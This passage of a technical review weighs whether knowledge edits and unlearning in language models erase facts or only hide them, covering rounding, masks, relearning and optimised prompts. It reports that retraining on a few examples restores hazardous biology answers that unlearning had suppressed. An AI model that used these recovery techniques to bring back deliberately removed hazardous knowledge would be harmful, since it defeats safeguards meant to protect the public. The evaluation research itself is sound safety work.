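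Edits give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with PMET, the locate-and-edit method also used in the prefix tests. The model gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time when the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, but only 2.9% of the time when it was the second. The unedited model scored 50.6% on the first kind of question and 41.7% on the second, presumably for the original answers, so the second kind wasn't much harder to begin with.

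A larger test on MQuAKE also measured how often edited models gave the old answer. The table gives percentages for replies without step-by-step reasoning. "Early" and "late" refer to the position of the edited fact in the chain of facts needed to answer the question.

| Model | New answer, early | New answer, late | Old answer, early | Old answer, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 6.0 | 7.0 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
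| After PMET | 12.1 | 6.5 | 23.6 | 41.9 |
| After IFMET | 20.2 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 24.3 |

When the edited fact came late, the old answer appeared almost as often after a PMET edit as before any edit. Copying can't explain this, because the question contains neither the subject nor the old answer.

IFMET, Zhang and colleagues' method, makes an ordinary PMET edit, then a second edit to deeper feed-forward blocks using a two-step prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On a smaller set of questions, multi-step accuracy rose from 15.9% with PMET to 28.4% with IFMET. It was only 17.7% when the second edit used a one-step prompt, and 15.1% when the second edit changed shallow layers instead. The gain therefore needed both the deeper layers and the two-step prompt, which is good evidence that direct and indirect questions depend on different weights. However,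 the two-step prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from similar wording.

If this account is right, an edited model should do much better when it writes out the intermediate step, because the word "Spain" then has a token of its own and can produce the edited key. In the MQuAKE test, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised PMET's share of new answers on late edits from 6.5% to 11.9%, but the share of old answers rose slightly too, from 41.9% to 43.2%. The gain in new answers is far smaller than the account predicts, though GPT-J, a model from 2021, may be too poor at written reasoning for a fair test.

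*CaKE* extends the analysis to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, it took questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and replaced the internal representation of France at the last token with that of China. The answer changed to match the new country, in this example to the renminbi, in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Replacing the relation, such as currency with capital, changed the answer to match in about 56% of cases for Llama and 55% for Qwen.

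The paper also compares ROME, which edits early layers, with WISE, which edits later ones. ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first. This opposite pattern would result if the model carried out the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. General damage from editing could explain poor results for either method, but it wouldn't produce this pattern.

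CaKE trains small additional matrices in every layer on made-up tasks that require the new fact. Suppose the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one task, that person wears green, two other people wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, the model is told which pages of a book mention Japan and China, and must give the page that mentions this person's country. The training sentences don't contain the test questions, so the model can't pass the test by repeating those sentences.

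After editing with ROME, Llama-3-8B answered 86.8% of the separate steps in MQuAKE correctly but only 17.6% of the multi-step questions. With CaKE, it answered 90.6% of the steps and 57.3% of the multi-step questions correctly. With IFMET, it answered 23.2% of the multi-step questions correctly, though CaKE's researchers had to reimplement IFMET because the original code wasn't available.

As with MAKE's scores, a wrong answer here can differ from the old one. In one of the paper's examples, an edit changes the American baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship to British, and the model has to name the capital of his country. It answered "Moscow" after MEMIT and "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit. Neither is the old answer, Washington, so only a count of old answers, like the one for PMET, can show that the model still used the original fact.

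### An association without a relation

An edit might remove the fact that Harry went to Hogwarts and still leave the two names connected. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) shows that a model can learn this loose connection separately from the fact.

They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion, and fine-tuned models on them in one of two forms. The first stated each fact plainly, in ten wordings. The second always put the question and the answer in separate statements. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and then add that the capital of Andoria is green. In such passages, Andoria appears alongside the wrong cities as often as alongside the right one.

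Plain statements and indirect passages both taught Llama-3-8B to answer every simple question correctly. But on questions that combined two facts, the model scored 38.8% after the plain statements and 92.5% after the indirect passages. On reversed questions, it scored 52.5% and 97.5%, respectively.

A negation test helps explain the difference. Zhang, Li and Wu compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on plain statements, the two probabilities were almost the same. The model had learned that the words belong together but almost nothing about how they are related.

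To find where each kind of learning was located, researchers reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values over progressively larger ranges of layers. When the model had been trained on plain statements, its answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Its performance on questions that needed reasoning depended on the lowest third of the layers, regardless of the form of training.

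Fine-tuning a model on "Harry Potter went to school at Ilvermorny" may teach it to output the new object, "Ilvermorny", after those words without giving it a fact it can use in reasoning. The edit would still get a perfect efficacy score.

More speculatively, if an edit to lower layers changes the relation, a loose association between Harry and the old object, Hogwarts, may survive in the middle layers. The model would then tend to produce "Hogwarts" whenever Harry appears, and "Hogwarts" would be its most likely answer to many indirect questions. A tester could check for this with the negation test. If "Hogwarts" has a probability of 6% after "Harry went to school at" and 5% after "Harry did not go to school at", most of what remains is probably association. If the probabilities are 6% and 0.1%, the relation itself has probably survived.

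The study added new facts to trained models, however, and did not edit or delete any. A model that has read about Hogwarts thousands of times may store that fact differently. The location also isn't fixed. When Zhang, Li and Wu trained only the lowest layers on plain statements, the models did no better on reasoning questions. They suggest that the loose associations formed in those layers instead. Their finding that reasoning depends on the lowest third of the layers is also hard to reconcile with the deep lookups in GPT-J. The two findings come from different models that learned their facts in different ways, so both would need to be tested in one model to tell whether they conflict.

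### Feed-forward vectors, embeddings and signatures

Several newer deletion methods change other parts of the network, and their results give some indirect evidence of what those parts hold. These methods are designed to remove everything a model knows about a topic or a person, so their scores don't apply directly to removing a single fact.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits feed-forward blocks by topic instead of by subject. Each block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and a single vector often mixes several topics. PISCES separates the topics with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. It picks the features whose most strongly associated words belong to the unwanted topic, alters them and reconstructs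 the vectors.

The table gives average results for eleven topics, including Harry Potter and baseball, as percentages of the original model's score. "After retraining" means after fine-tuning on text about the topic, with the answers to the test questions removed.

| Model | Method | Topic (lower is better) | Related topics (higher is better) | Topic after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
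| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally before retraining. Retraining restores most of the original score after RMU and about two thirds of it after PISCES, so the topic's features in the feed-forward vectors seem to carry a good part of the knowledge that RMU leaves behind. On Gemma, MEMIT does as well as PISCES after retraining, but the MEMIT-edited model has also lost more than 60% of its score on related topics, so general damage may explain this.

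PISCES gives the features negative values rather than just deleting them, so the vectors push against the topic. This may be one reason for the low scores before retraining, and it is closer to suppression than "erasure" in the paper's title suggests.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) left PISCES out of their main comparison in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* because of a further weakness: it suppresses what the model writes in free-form answers but does poorly on multiple-choice questions. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Suslik and Geva also worked on PISCES.

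Their own method, EMBER, changes token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It breaks the embeddings into features that groups of tokens share, finds those that belong to the topic and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (part that comes from the topic's features)

EMBER subtracts exactly the part it estimated when δ = 1. Larger values often worked better, but they leave an opposite signal behind, much as PISCES does. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic.

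Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 84.4% of multiple-choice questions about 18 topics correctly, where chance is 25%. EMBER alone lowered its accuracy to 45.8%. Random noise in the same embeddings, scaled to the size of EMBER's changes, lowered it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the change matters.

The most informative result comes from adding EMBER to RMU. RMU alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 22.8%, and RMU with EMBER lowered it to 22.2%, so the two models score about the same and neither does better than chance. After retraining on text about the topics, accuracy was about 70% with RMU alone and 47% with both. For CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress features of the topic, adding EMBER lowered accuracy after retraining from 76% to 52%. The lowest accuracy after retraining, 35%, came from combining EMBER with a feature-based edit of the feed-forward blocks.

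Suslik and colleagues take this as evidence that embeddings hold knowledge of their own, but the facts may still be in the blocks. The early blocks compute their keys from the embeddings, so a changed embedding for "Hogwarts" may produce a key that no longer retrieves those facts. The results show that access to the knowledge depends on the embeddings, but not whether the knowledge itself is gone. Other keys may still retrieve it. As Suslik and colleagues point out, an edit to English tokens would not block questions about the same topic in another language that reach it through different tokens.

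Adding EMBER also made removal less effective on free-form questions. For RMU on Llama, the share of correct answers rose from 4.2% to 8.1%, though this is still far below the original 67.1%. The rise again shows that testing with one form of question can't replace testing with another.

A third approach starts from the model's internal activity. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) record activations in the feed-forward blocks for prompts about one person and for prompts about other subjects. The difference between the two averages is that person's *signature*. When the stream points unusually strongly in the signature's direction, a temporary module weakens only that part. The researchers then train the model to behave the same way without the module.

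Prompts using aliases, descriptions, clues, other languages and similar approaches recovered information about the forgotten people from Llama-3.1-8B 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterward. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the rate was 74.6%, higher than before unlearning. After the signature method, direct requests for a profile of the person succeeded in 12.9% of cases, while indirect prompts succeeded more often, in 22.5% of cases when they used only an alias and 32.8% when they were in other languages.

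Mahmood and colleagues also report a measure of "internal" activity called EL10, which adds up the probability of words linked to the person over the first ten steps of a reply and divides the total by the original model's. It can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the reply. After unlearning, a three-billion-parameter Llama model never mentioned the forgotten names, so it would have passed a check of its replies alone. But its EL10 was 3.06, which means the related words were about three times as probable as before.

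EL10 is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not its internal states. The training also directly penalises the probability of the person's name, and EL10 uses parts of the name when it lacks other words, so a low EL10 is partly a result of what the method trains for. Mahmood and colleagues call it a proxy and do not claim that it proves deletion.

### Information that is present but unused

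A model can hold information at some point in the network without using it for its answer, so finding "Hogwarts" inside an edited model does not by itself show that the edit has failed. This has been measured in models answering multi-step questions.

*CaKE* reports how often the intermediate answer was readable with Patchscopes at the last token of a two-step question. Patchscopes inserts an internal vector into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words. Every question in the comparison combined two facts that the model could state separately. The second group contained questions that the model failed, although it could use the same intermediate answer in some other question.

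| Model | Result on the two-step question | Intermediate answer readable | Final answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wrong, but correct in another context | 59.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 52.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong, but correct in another context | 63.7% | 39.4% |

In Qwen, the intermediate answer was readable more often when the model failed than when it succeeded. The paper attributes these failures to a signal too weak to trigger the second step. Strengthening the signal by feeding a later layer's vector back into an earlier layer often corrected the answer, which supports this explanation.

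The table also shows the opposite error. For about a third of the questions that Llama answered correctly, the reading found no intermediate answer. Either the model took a shortcut, or it used information that Patchscopes couldn't decode into words. The logit lens has a similar limit, since it reads a middle layer with a matrix that the model uses only after its last layer. Even if it finds no trace of the original object, the fact may still be there in a form that later layers can use.

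A *linear classifier on activations* avoids some of these limits. A tester trains it to read a particular kind of information, such as a person's school, from the model's internal state. But if the training examples include Harry, the classifier can learn to output "Hogwarts" whenever it detects him, even if the model has kept nothing about his school. Testing it on people who were not in the training examples reduces this problem. Running it on a model that never learned the fact would show how much it can infer from other information the model has about them.

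To find out whether a model uses the information such a tool detects, a tester has to change that information and see whether the answer changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with the implicit subject in GPT-J. In the Harry Potter case, she could weaken the direction for "Hogwarts" in the middle layers and ask again where Harry would post a letter from. If this changes the reply but weakening the direction for another school does not, the model was using the information. The model may still have derived "Hogwarts" from "Gryffindor" a few layers earlier, so she would need to repeat the test with "Gryffindor" before concluding that the fact is stored.

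## Changing the weights to see whether the fact returns

A tester who can change a model's weights can check for a suppressed fact without finding the right indirect question. She makes a change that contains no information about the target fact, then asks the direct question again. If the model gives the original object, and luck can't explain it, the information was already in the edited weights, so the edit had suppressed the fact without erasing it. The content of the change matters more than its size, because retraining can shift every weight without teaching the model anything about Harry Potter, while a change to a few weights might be enough to encode "Hogwarts".

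Rounding the weights is the cleanest test because it uses no text and so cannot supply the answer. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and four bits can represent only 16 different values. Suppose the available values are 0.01 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.031 to 0.034. Both round to 0.03, so rounding cancels the change. If this happens to most of the weights that unlearning moved, the rounded model behaves much as the original would after rounding. Rounding to four bits brought back most of the answers that Qian and colleagues' Llama model had lost to gradient ascent, which had probably moved the weights just far enough to change the replies. A method that moves weights further should withstand rounding better even if it also only suppresses the fact, so failing to recover a fact by rounding is only weak evidence that it was erased.

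### One mask for thousands of edits

Most other changes to the weights require training, and training could introduce the answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a change on some edited facts and testing it on others. The change is a binary mask, the same size as the edited weight matrix, that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't restore the original weights, which would trivially bring back the old fact.

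They made 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact and trained a single mask on all of them. For each edit, they loaded that edit's own matrix, applied the shared mask and adjusted only the mask. The training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = β × KL + max(0, *s* − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − *m*)

- KL measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the unedited model's, and β sets its weight. This term discourages general damage.
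- *s* is the share of weights that the mask deletes. The second term penalises anything above 10%.
- *m* is the log-probability of the original object minus that of the new one. The third term is zero only if *m* is at least 3, which makes the original object about 20 times as probable as the new one.

They then tested the mask on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained on a batch of 1,000 edits, tested on another 1,000 and masked only one of the layers that MEMIT had changed. The table gives the results for unseen edits, in percent.

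| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Original object more probable than new | Same top prediction as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Before masking, the first of these scores was below 2% in every case except MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where it was 7.2%. The mask also repaired some of the damage from editing. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 when ROME edited GPT-2 XL and fell to 25.7 with the mask. On Llama after MEMIT, however, the mask raised perplexity further, from 10.8 to 12.5.

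In GPT-2 XL, the mask mostly deleted weights that ROME had changed little. Only 18% of the deleted weights were among those with large changes, and the average change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. A cruder method, deleting the 30% of weights that had changed most, reversed over 90% of edits as measured by the preference score, but it removed three times as much of the layer as the mask did.

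### Whether the old fact came back

A model can rank the original object above the new one without retaining the original fact. If a mask only weakened the new object until the model favored neither object, the original would still rank higher about half the time, and more often where the subject's name gives a clue, as a French name does to someone's native language.

The preference score can exceed what a full restoration would give. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the true object in about 78% of CounterFact cases, by the figures in the ROME paper, while the masked model preferred it in 82% of the test cases. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ. But some overshoot is to be expected, because the training target is a wide margin in favour of the original object, whether or not the unedited model had one.

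The top prediction is a better check because weakening the new object would not, by itself, put the model's earlier answer back on top. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77% of unseen cases. But the unedited model often didn't rank the original object first. Over 1,000 prompts, it gave that object an average probability of only 4.5%. If an answer needs a probability of at least 10% to come top, the original object came top in at most 45% of those prompts. Much of the agreement must then be on other words, perhaps "the" or "a". The return of such a word shows that the mask cancelled the edit's effect, but not that a fact came back.

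The figures for Llama are stranger. The unedited model gave the original object an average probability of about 0.0025%, and the edited model gave the new object only 0.02%, even though editing had changed the top prediction in over 99% of cases. This may be because the measurement used a form of the word that the model doesn't normally produce, such as the one without a leading space. A more direct test would take only the facts that the unedited model answered correctly and count how often the original object became the top answer again.

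Because Holmov and colleagues trained the mask without the test facts, it could not have stored their answers one by one, although the mask for a GPT-2 XL layer has about ten million positions, more than enough to encode 3,000 answers. It could still have learned general patterns, because the training and test edits come from the same ten relations, and the 3,000 training edits have only 236 different original objects and 1,284 different pairs of old and new object. A mask that had learned to make "French" more likely than "English" for native languages could reverse an unseen edit with that pair even if the model had lost the fact.

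Holmov and colleagues therefore also tried the ROME mask on 1,000 edits from ten new relations. The original object scored higher than the new one in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL, hardly lower than before, but in only 59% on Llama, down from 79%. Habits specific to a relation can't explain much of the GPT-2 XL result, but they may explain a good deal of the Llama result, since 59% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Holmov and colleagues report only the preference score for this test, so it doesn't establish whether the old answers returned.

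### Attention and the blocked edits

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each block adds to the score of the original or new object. In GPT-2 XL, the block edited by ROME added 4.55 to the new object's score, compared with 0.13 for the original object in the unedited model. Attention blocks in later layers then added far more than usual. In Llama, the contribution at the edited layer rose modestly, and attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. Contributions from later feed-forward blocks followed broadly similar patterns for old and new objects. The mask removed the jump in attention contributions and changed the feed-forward contributions much less.

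They call the surge "overattention" and argue that edits work by drawing attention away from the old fact, which stays in place. The measurement fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. An attention block's output depends on both how strongly it attends to a token and the signal at that token. If the edited block writes a much larger signal at the subject's name, a later attention block will carry a larger signal to the end of the prompt even if its attention hasn't shifted. In the usual account of recall, attention moves the answer from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, so it should move a new answer the same way.

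Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask deletes. However, ROME had little chance to make the edits without those weights, because it can change only one matrix and the mask was applied to that matrix. ROME's formula makes the matrix return exactly the new value, so deleting any tenth of the entries may also spoil an edit. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall depends on which weights are missing.

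The study is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits share a weakness, and that a tester can undo many of them without knowing the facts involved. It is less direct evidence that the edits suppress old facts rather than remove them. ROME adds a change to only one matrix, so some of the old fact probably remains, but the scores don't distinguish the old fact returning from the new answer weakening.

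### Retraining on other removed facts

Relearning tests apply a similar idea to unlearning. Earlier versions retrained a model on a few of the deleted facts and measured how quickly the rest came back. But any model can learn a fact from text that states it, and nobody knew how much faster a model should learn a fact that had only been hidden. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) instead tested whether retraining on some of the deleted facts restored different ones.

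Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where θ is the weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) the weights afterward, *Y* the correct answer, and *I* the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about the other. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

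Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they estimate it by attacking the model. They unlearn a set of facts and divide the set at random into *T*, which the attacker sees, and *V*, which the attacker doesn't. The attacker retrains the model on *T* and then tests it on *V*. In their experiments, *T* had 628 questions and *V* had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that only hid the facts in one format would not pass.

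The test works only if the facts in *V* are independent of those in *T*. If *T* contained "Ron Weasley went to Hogwarts" and *V* asked about Harry, retraining would teach the model most of the answer, so a rise in accuracy wouldn't show whether the original fact had survived. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when King Juan Carlos of Spain took the throne. If retraining on the Pac-Man date brings back the king's, it must have weakened whatever stopped the model from giving dates it still held.

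Deeb and Roger measure the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each method tested: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The facts included dates of events and answers to general exam questions and to a filtered set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In one test, RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, no better than guessing, but retraining still recovered most of the deleted dates.

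The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on four-choice questions. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered 80% of the accuracy above chance.

They also tested the method on facts they knew had survived. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover facts that are still in the model, at least when something simple hides them. It might miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure.

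A high rate doesn't prove direct storage either. Juan Carlos became king two days after General Franco died, so a model that still stored the date of Franco's death could work out the year of the accession. Retraining might restore only the model's tendency to answer. Real events nearly always have such connections, but a model has no other facts from which to derive an invented birthday.

### Independence is easy to lose

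For the invented birthdays, unlike the real facts, the recovery rate was below 35% after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, although it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts a model learns in a short extra round of training are less deeply ingrained and easier to remove. If so, tests on invented facts, such as those about TOFU's fictional authors, overestimate how well unlearning works on facts from a model's original training.

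An earlier version of the experiment reached the opposite conclusion. A few names appeared in the set more than once, with different birthdays, and retraining brought the hidden birthdays back. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after those two methods disappeared. A few duplicates were enough to change the result, though it isn't obvious how, since a second birthday for the same name is a wrong answer.

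After retraining on the corrected set, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays answered at most 31.2% of the held-out questions correctly. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the best of several runs, and choosing the best run pushes the figure up.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on TOFU, turning its facts into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and training Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, yet its accuracy rose significantly on questions about authors who were not in the training questions. The model must have picked up some regularity in the question set, such as right answers tending to be longer or more specific than wrong ones. A rise in accuracy after relearning on this test therefore doesn't show that the model remembered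 anything.

The size of the rise in accuracy after retraining still matters. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who used RMU to make a model unlearn hazardous biology, then retrained it on five examples from the material it was meant to retain. Its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Five examples can't teach a subject. They might teach a model how to approach a multiple-choice test, but it would still need to know the subject to score that well.

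Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about prompts that a computer has optimised to bring back deleted answers. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

and they estimate that the correct answers in the hazardous-biology test amount to about 1,430 bits. The prompt is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain them. But capacity isn't content. The researchers who made that prompt had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the other answers.

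To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test's answers and optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions. The prompt then raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The answers could have entered the prompt through the model used to optimise it. But the prompt may also have helped the ordinary model retrieve facts already stored in its weights, as the trained prefix in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* did with unedited models. Repeating the optimisation on a model that wasn't trained on the answers would distinguish between these explanations.

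Later work examines which training material brings deleted answers back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover deleted answers even when retrained on data that doesn't overlap with them, and attributes this to sentence structure. Training on sentences built like the deleted ones restores the answers, and rewording the material during unlearning helps to prevent this. Facts with independent content can still share a form, so a tester who retrains on some dates and asks about others gives the deleted answers the best chance of returning, which makes the test more sensitive without leaking any answers.

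The most direct way to control for hidden overlap is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the deleted facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler models that represent facts as relations between vectors. For example, if an unlearned model reached 60% accuracy after retraining and the comparison model reached 35%, overlap and guessing could explain the 35%, and the other 25 points would suggest that some of the deleted information had survived.

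### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it, which is an accidental version of the test. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then trained them on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models given 1,000 edits from ZsRE produced the new object, before and after training on common-sense questions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

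| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA on average. That average depends heavily on the Llama 2 results, and full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits on GPT-J. They suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are often more fragile because the method places them in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where later training can overwrite them without penalty.

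After fine-tuning, an edited model can lose the new object without regaining the old one. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another edit changed the country of an Indian television programme to Poland, and in that case the model answered "India" again. Cheng and colleagues observe that models often answer with a common word of the right kind, but give examples rather than a count.

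Their CounterFact results are a little more informative, because success there means that the new object is more probable than the original one. Unedited Llama 2 gave the new object the higher probability in 20% of a sample of 100 cases. It did so in 99.1% of cases after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, and in 48.6% after subsequent full fine-tuning. If the old facts had fully returned, the figure should have fallen to around 20%. Fine-tuning may have reversed many edits and left the others intact, or it may have removed the model's preference for either object. Counting how often the model replies with the original object would distinguish these two possibilities.

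The paper also reports, as a surprising result, that fine-tuning only some of the layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. With 1,000 edits on Llama 2, edit success was 57.8% after training only the edited layers and 60.3% after training only the others, compared with 90.55% after training all layers. But in the main results for the same model, editing method and number of edits, edit success was between 48.6% and 56.9% after training all layers, and 90.55% is the figure for GPT-2 XL. The comparison may therefore use a figure from the wrong model, in which case it doesn't support the surprising result.

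### An edit that removes recited passages

In the mask study, deleting weights brought old answers back. However, when Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire deleted parts of a model's weights to stop it from reciting its training text, the model also lost some facts (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

Their method looks at how much a model's prediction error would change if one altered the weights in a given direction. This is the *curvature* of the error in that direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions matter a great deal, but they differ from passage to passage. Averaged over a lot of text, they look flat, while the directions that serve many kinds of text keep a high average. Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple components and estimate the curvature of each as

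curvature of component (*i*, *j*) = λᵢ × μⱼ

μⱼ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the component's input, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the error is to the component's output. The method keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature and deletes the rest. It needs no list of passages to remove, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

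An edit to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell to 16.1%. An earlier method, which trains a mask on known passages, did nearly as well on the first set (6.0%), but the model still completed 60.0% of the quotations, which the mask had not been trained on.

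The effect on other abilities varied widely. The table shows what share of its original score the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Facts given in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Comparing the two kinds of factual question helps show what was damaged. A model that could no longer understand questions or phrase answers would do badly on both. This model could still find a fact in a text it was given, so the damage was mainly to the facts in its weights or to the means of retrieving them. Any relearning or masking study could include the same control.

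The results also support the distinction between a passage and a fact. An edit that removed nearly all recitation left most factual recall in place, so a test of recitation would greatly overstate how much knowledge the edit had removed. The edit mostly affected rarer facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. However, Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by frequency only roughly, using results from an older OLMo model with different training data.

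A fact may survive the deletion of a component, because the component may only have retrieved it from elsewhere and the edit left all the other layers intact. Deletion still seems closer to erasure than ROME's added signal does, since it removes whatever the component contained. Retraining the model on some of the lost chief executives and asking about the others would help show whether the edit erased the facts or only blocked their retrieval, provided that none of the others had also run a company used in the retraining.

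## How low an indirect score should be after true removal

A model that never learned where Harry Potter went to school could still guess or infer "Hogwarts". Complete removal should therefore lower the score on indirect questions only to the level such a model would reach, which can be well above zero.

Some scores stay above zero even when nobody could guess the fact. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) taught Llama-2-7B facts about invented authors and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. The model scored 0.98 after this training and 0.36 before it, when it could not have known anything about the authors. Shared wording probably explains most of the 0.36. If the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", a model that guesses "Romance"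 in an otherwise identical sentence scores 0.8.

### How TOFU measures the baseline

With TOFU, it takes little compute to train a model without the facts being tested. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors from details the researchers had fixed in advance, such as birthplace, birth year and genre. In a trial without fixed details, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and books with titles about shadows and tides. A model might have guessed these details even for an author who wasn't in its training data.

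Maini and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all the authors and another, the *retain model*, on all except those to be forgotten. To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, they calculate for each question about the forgotten authors

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

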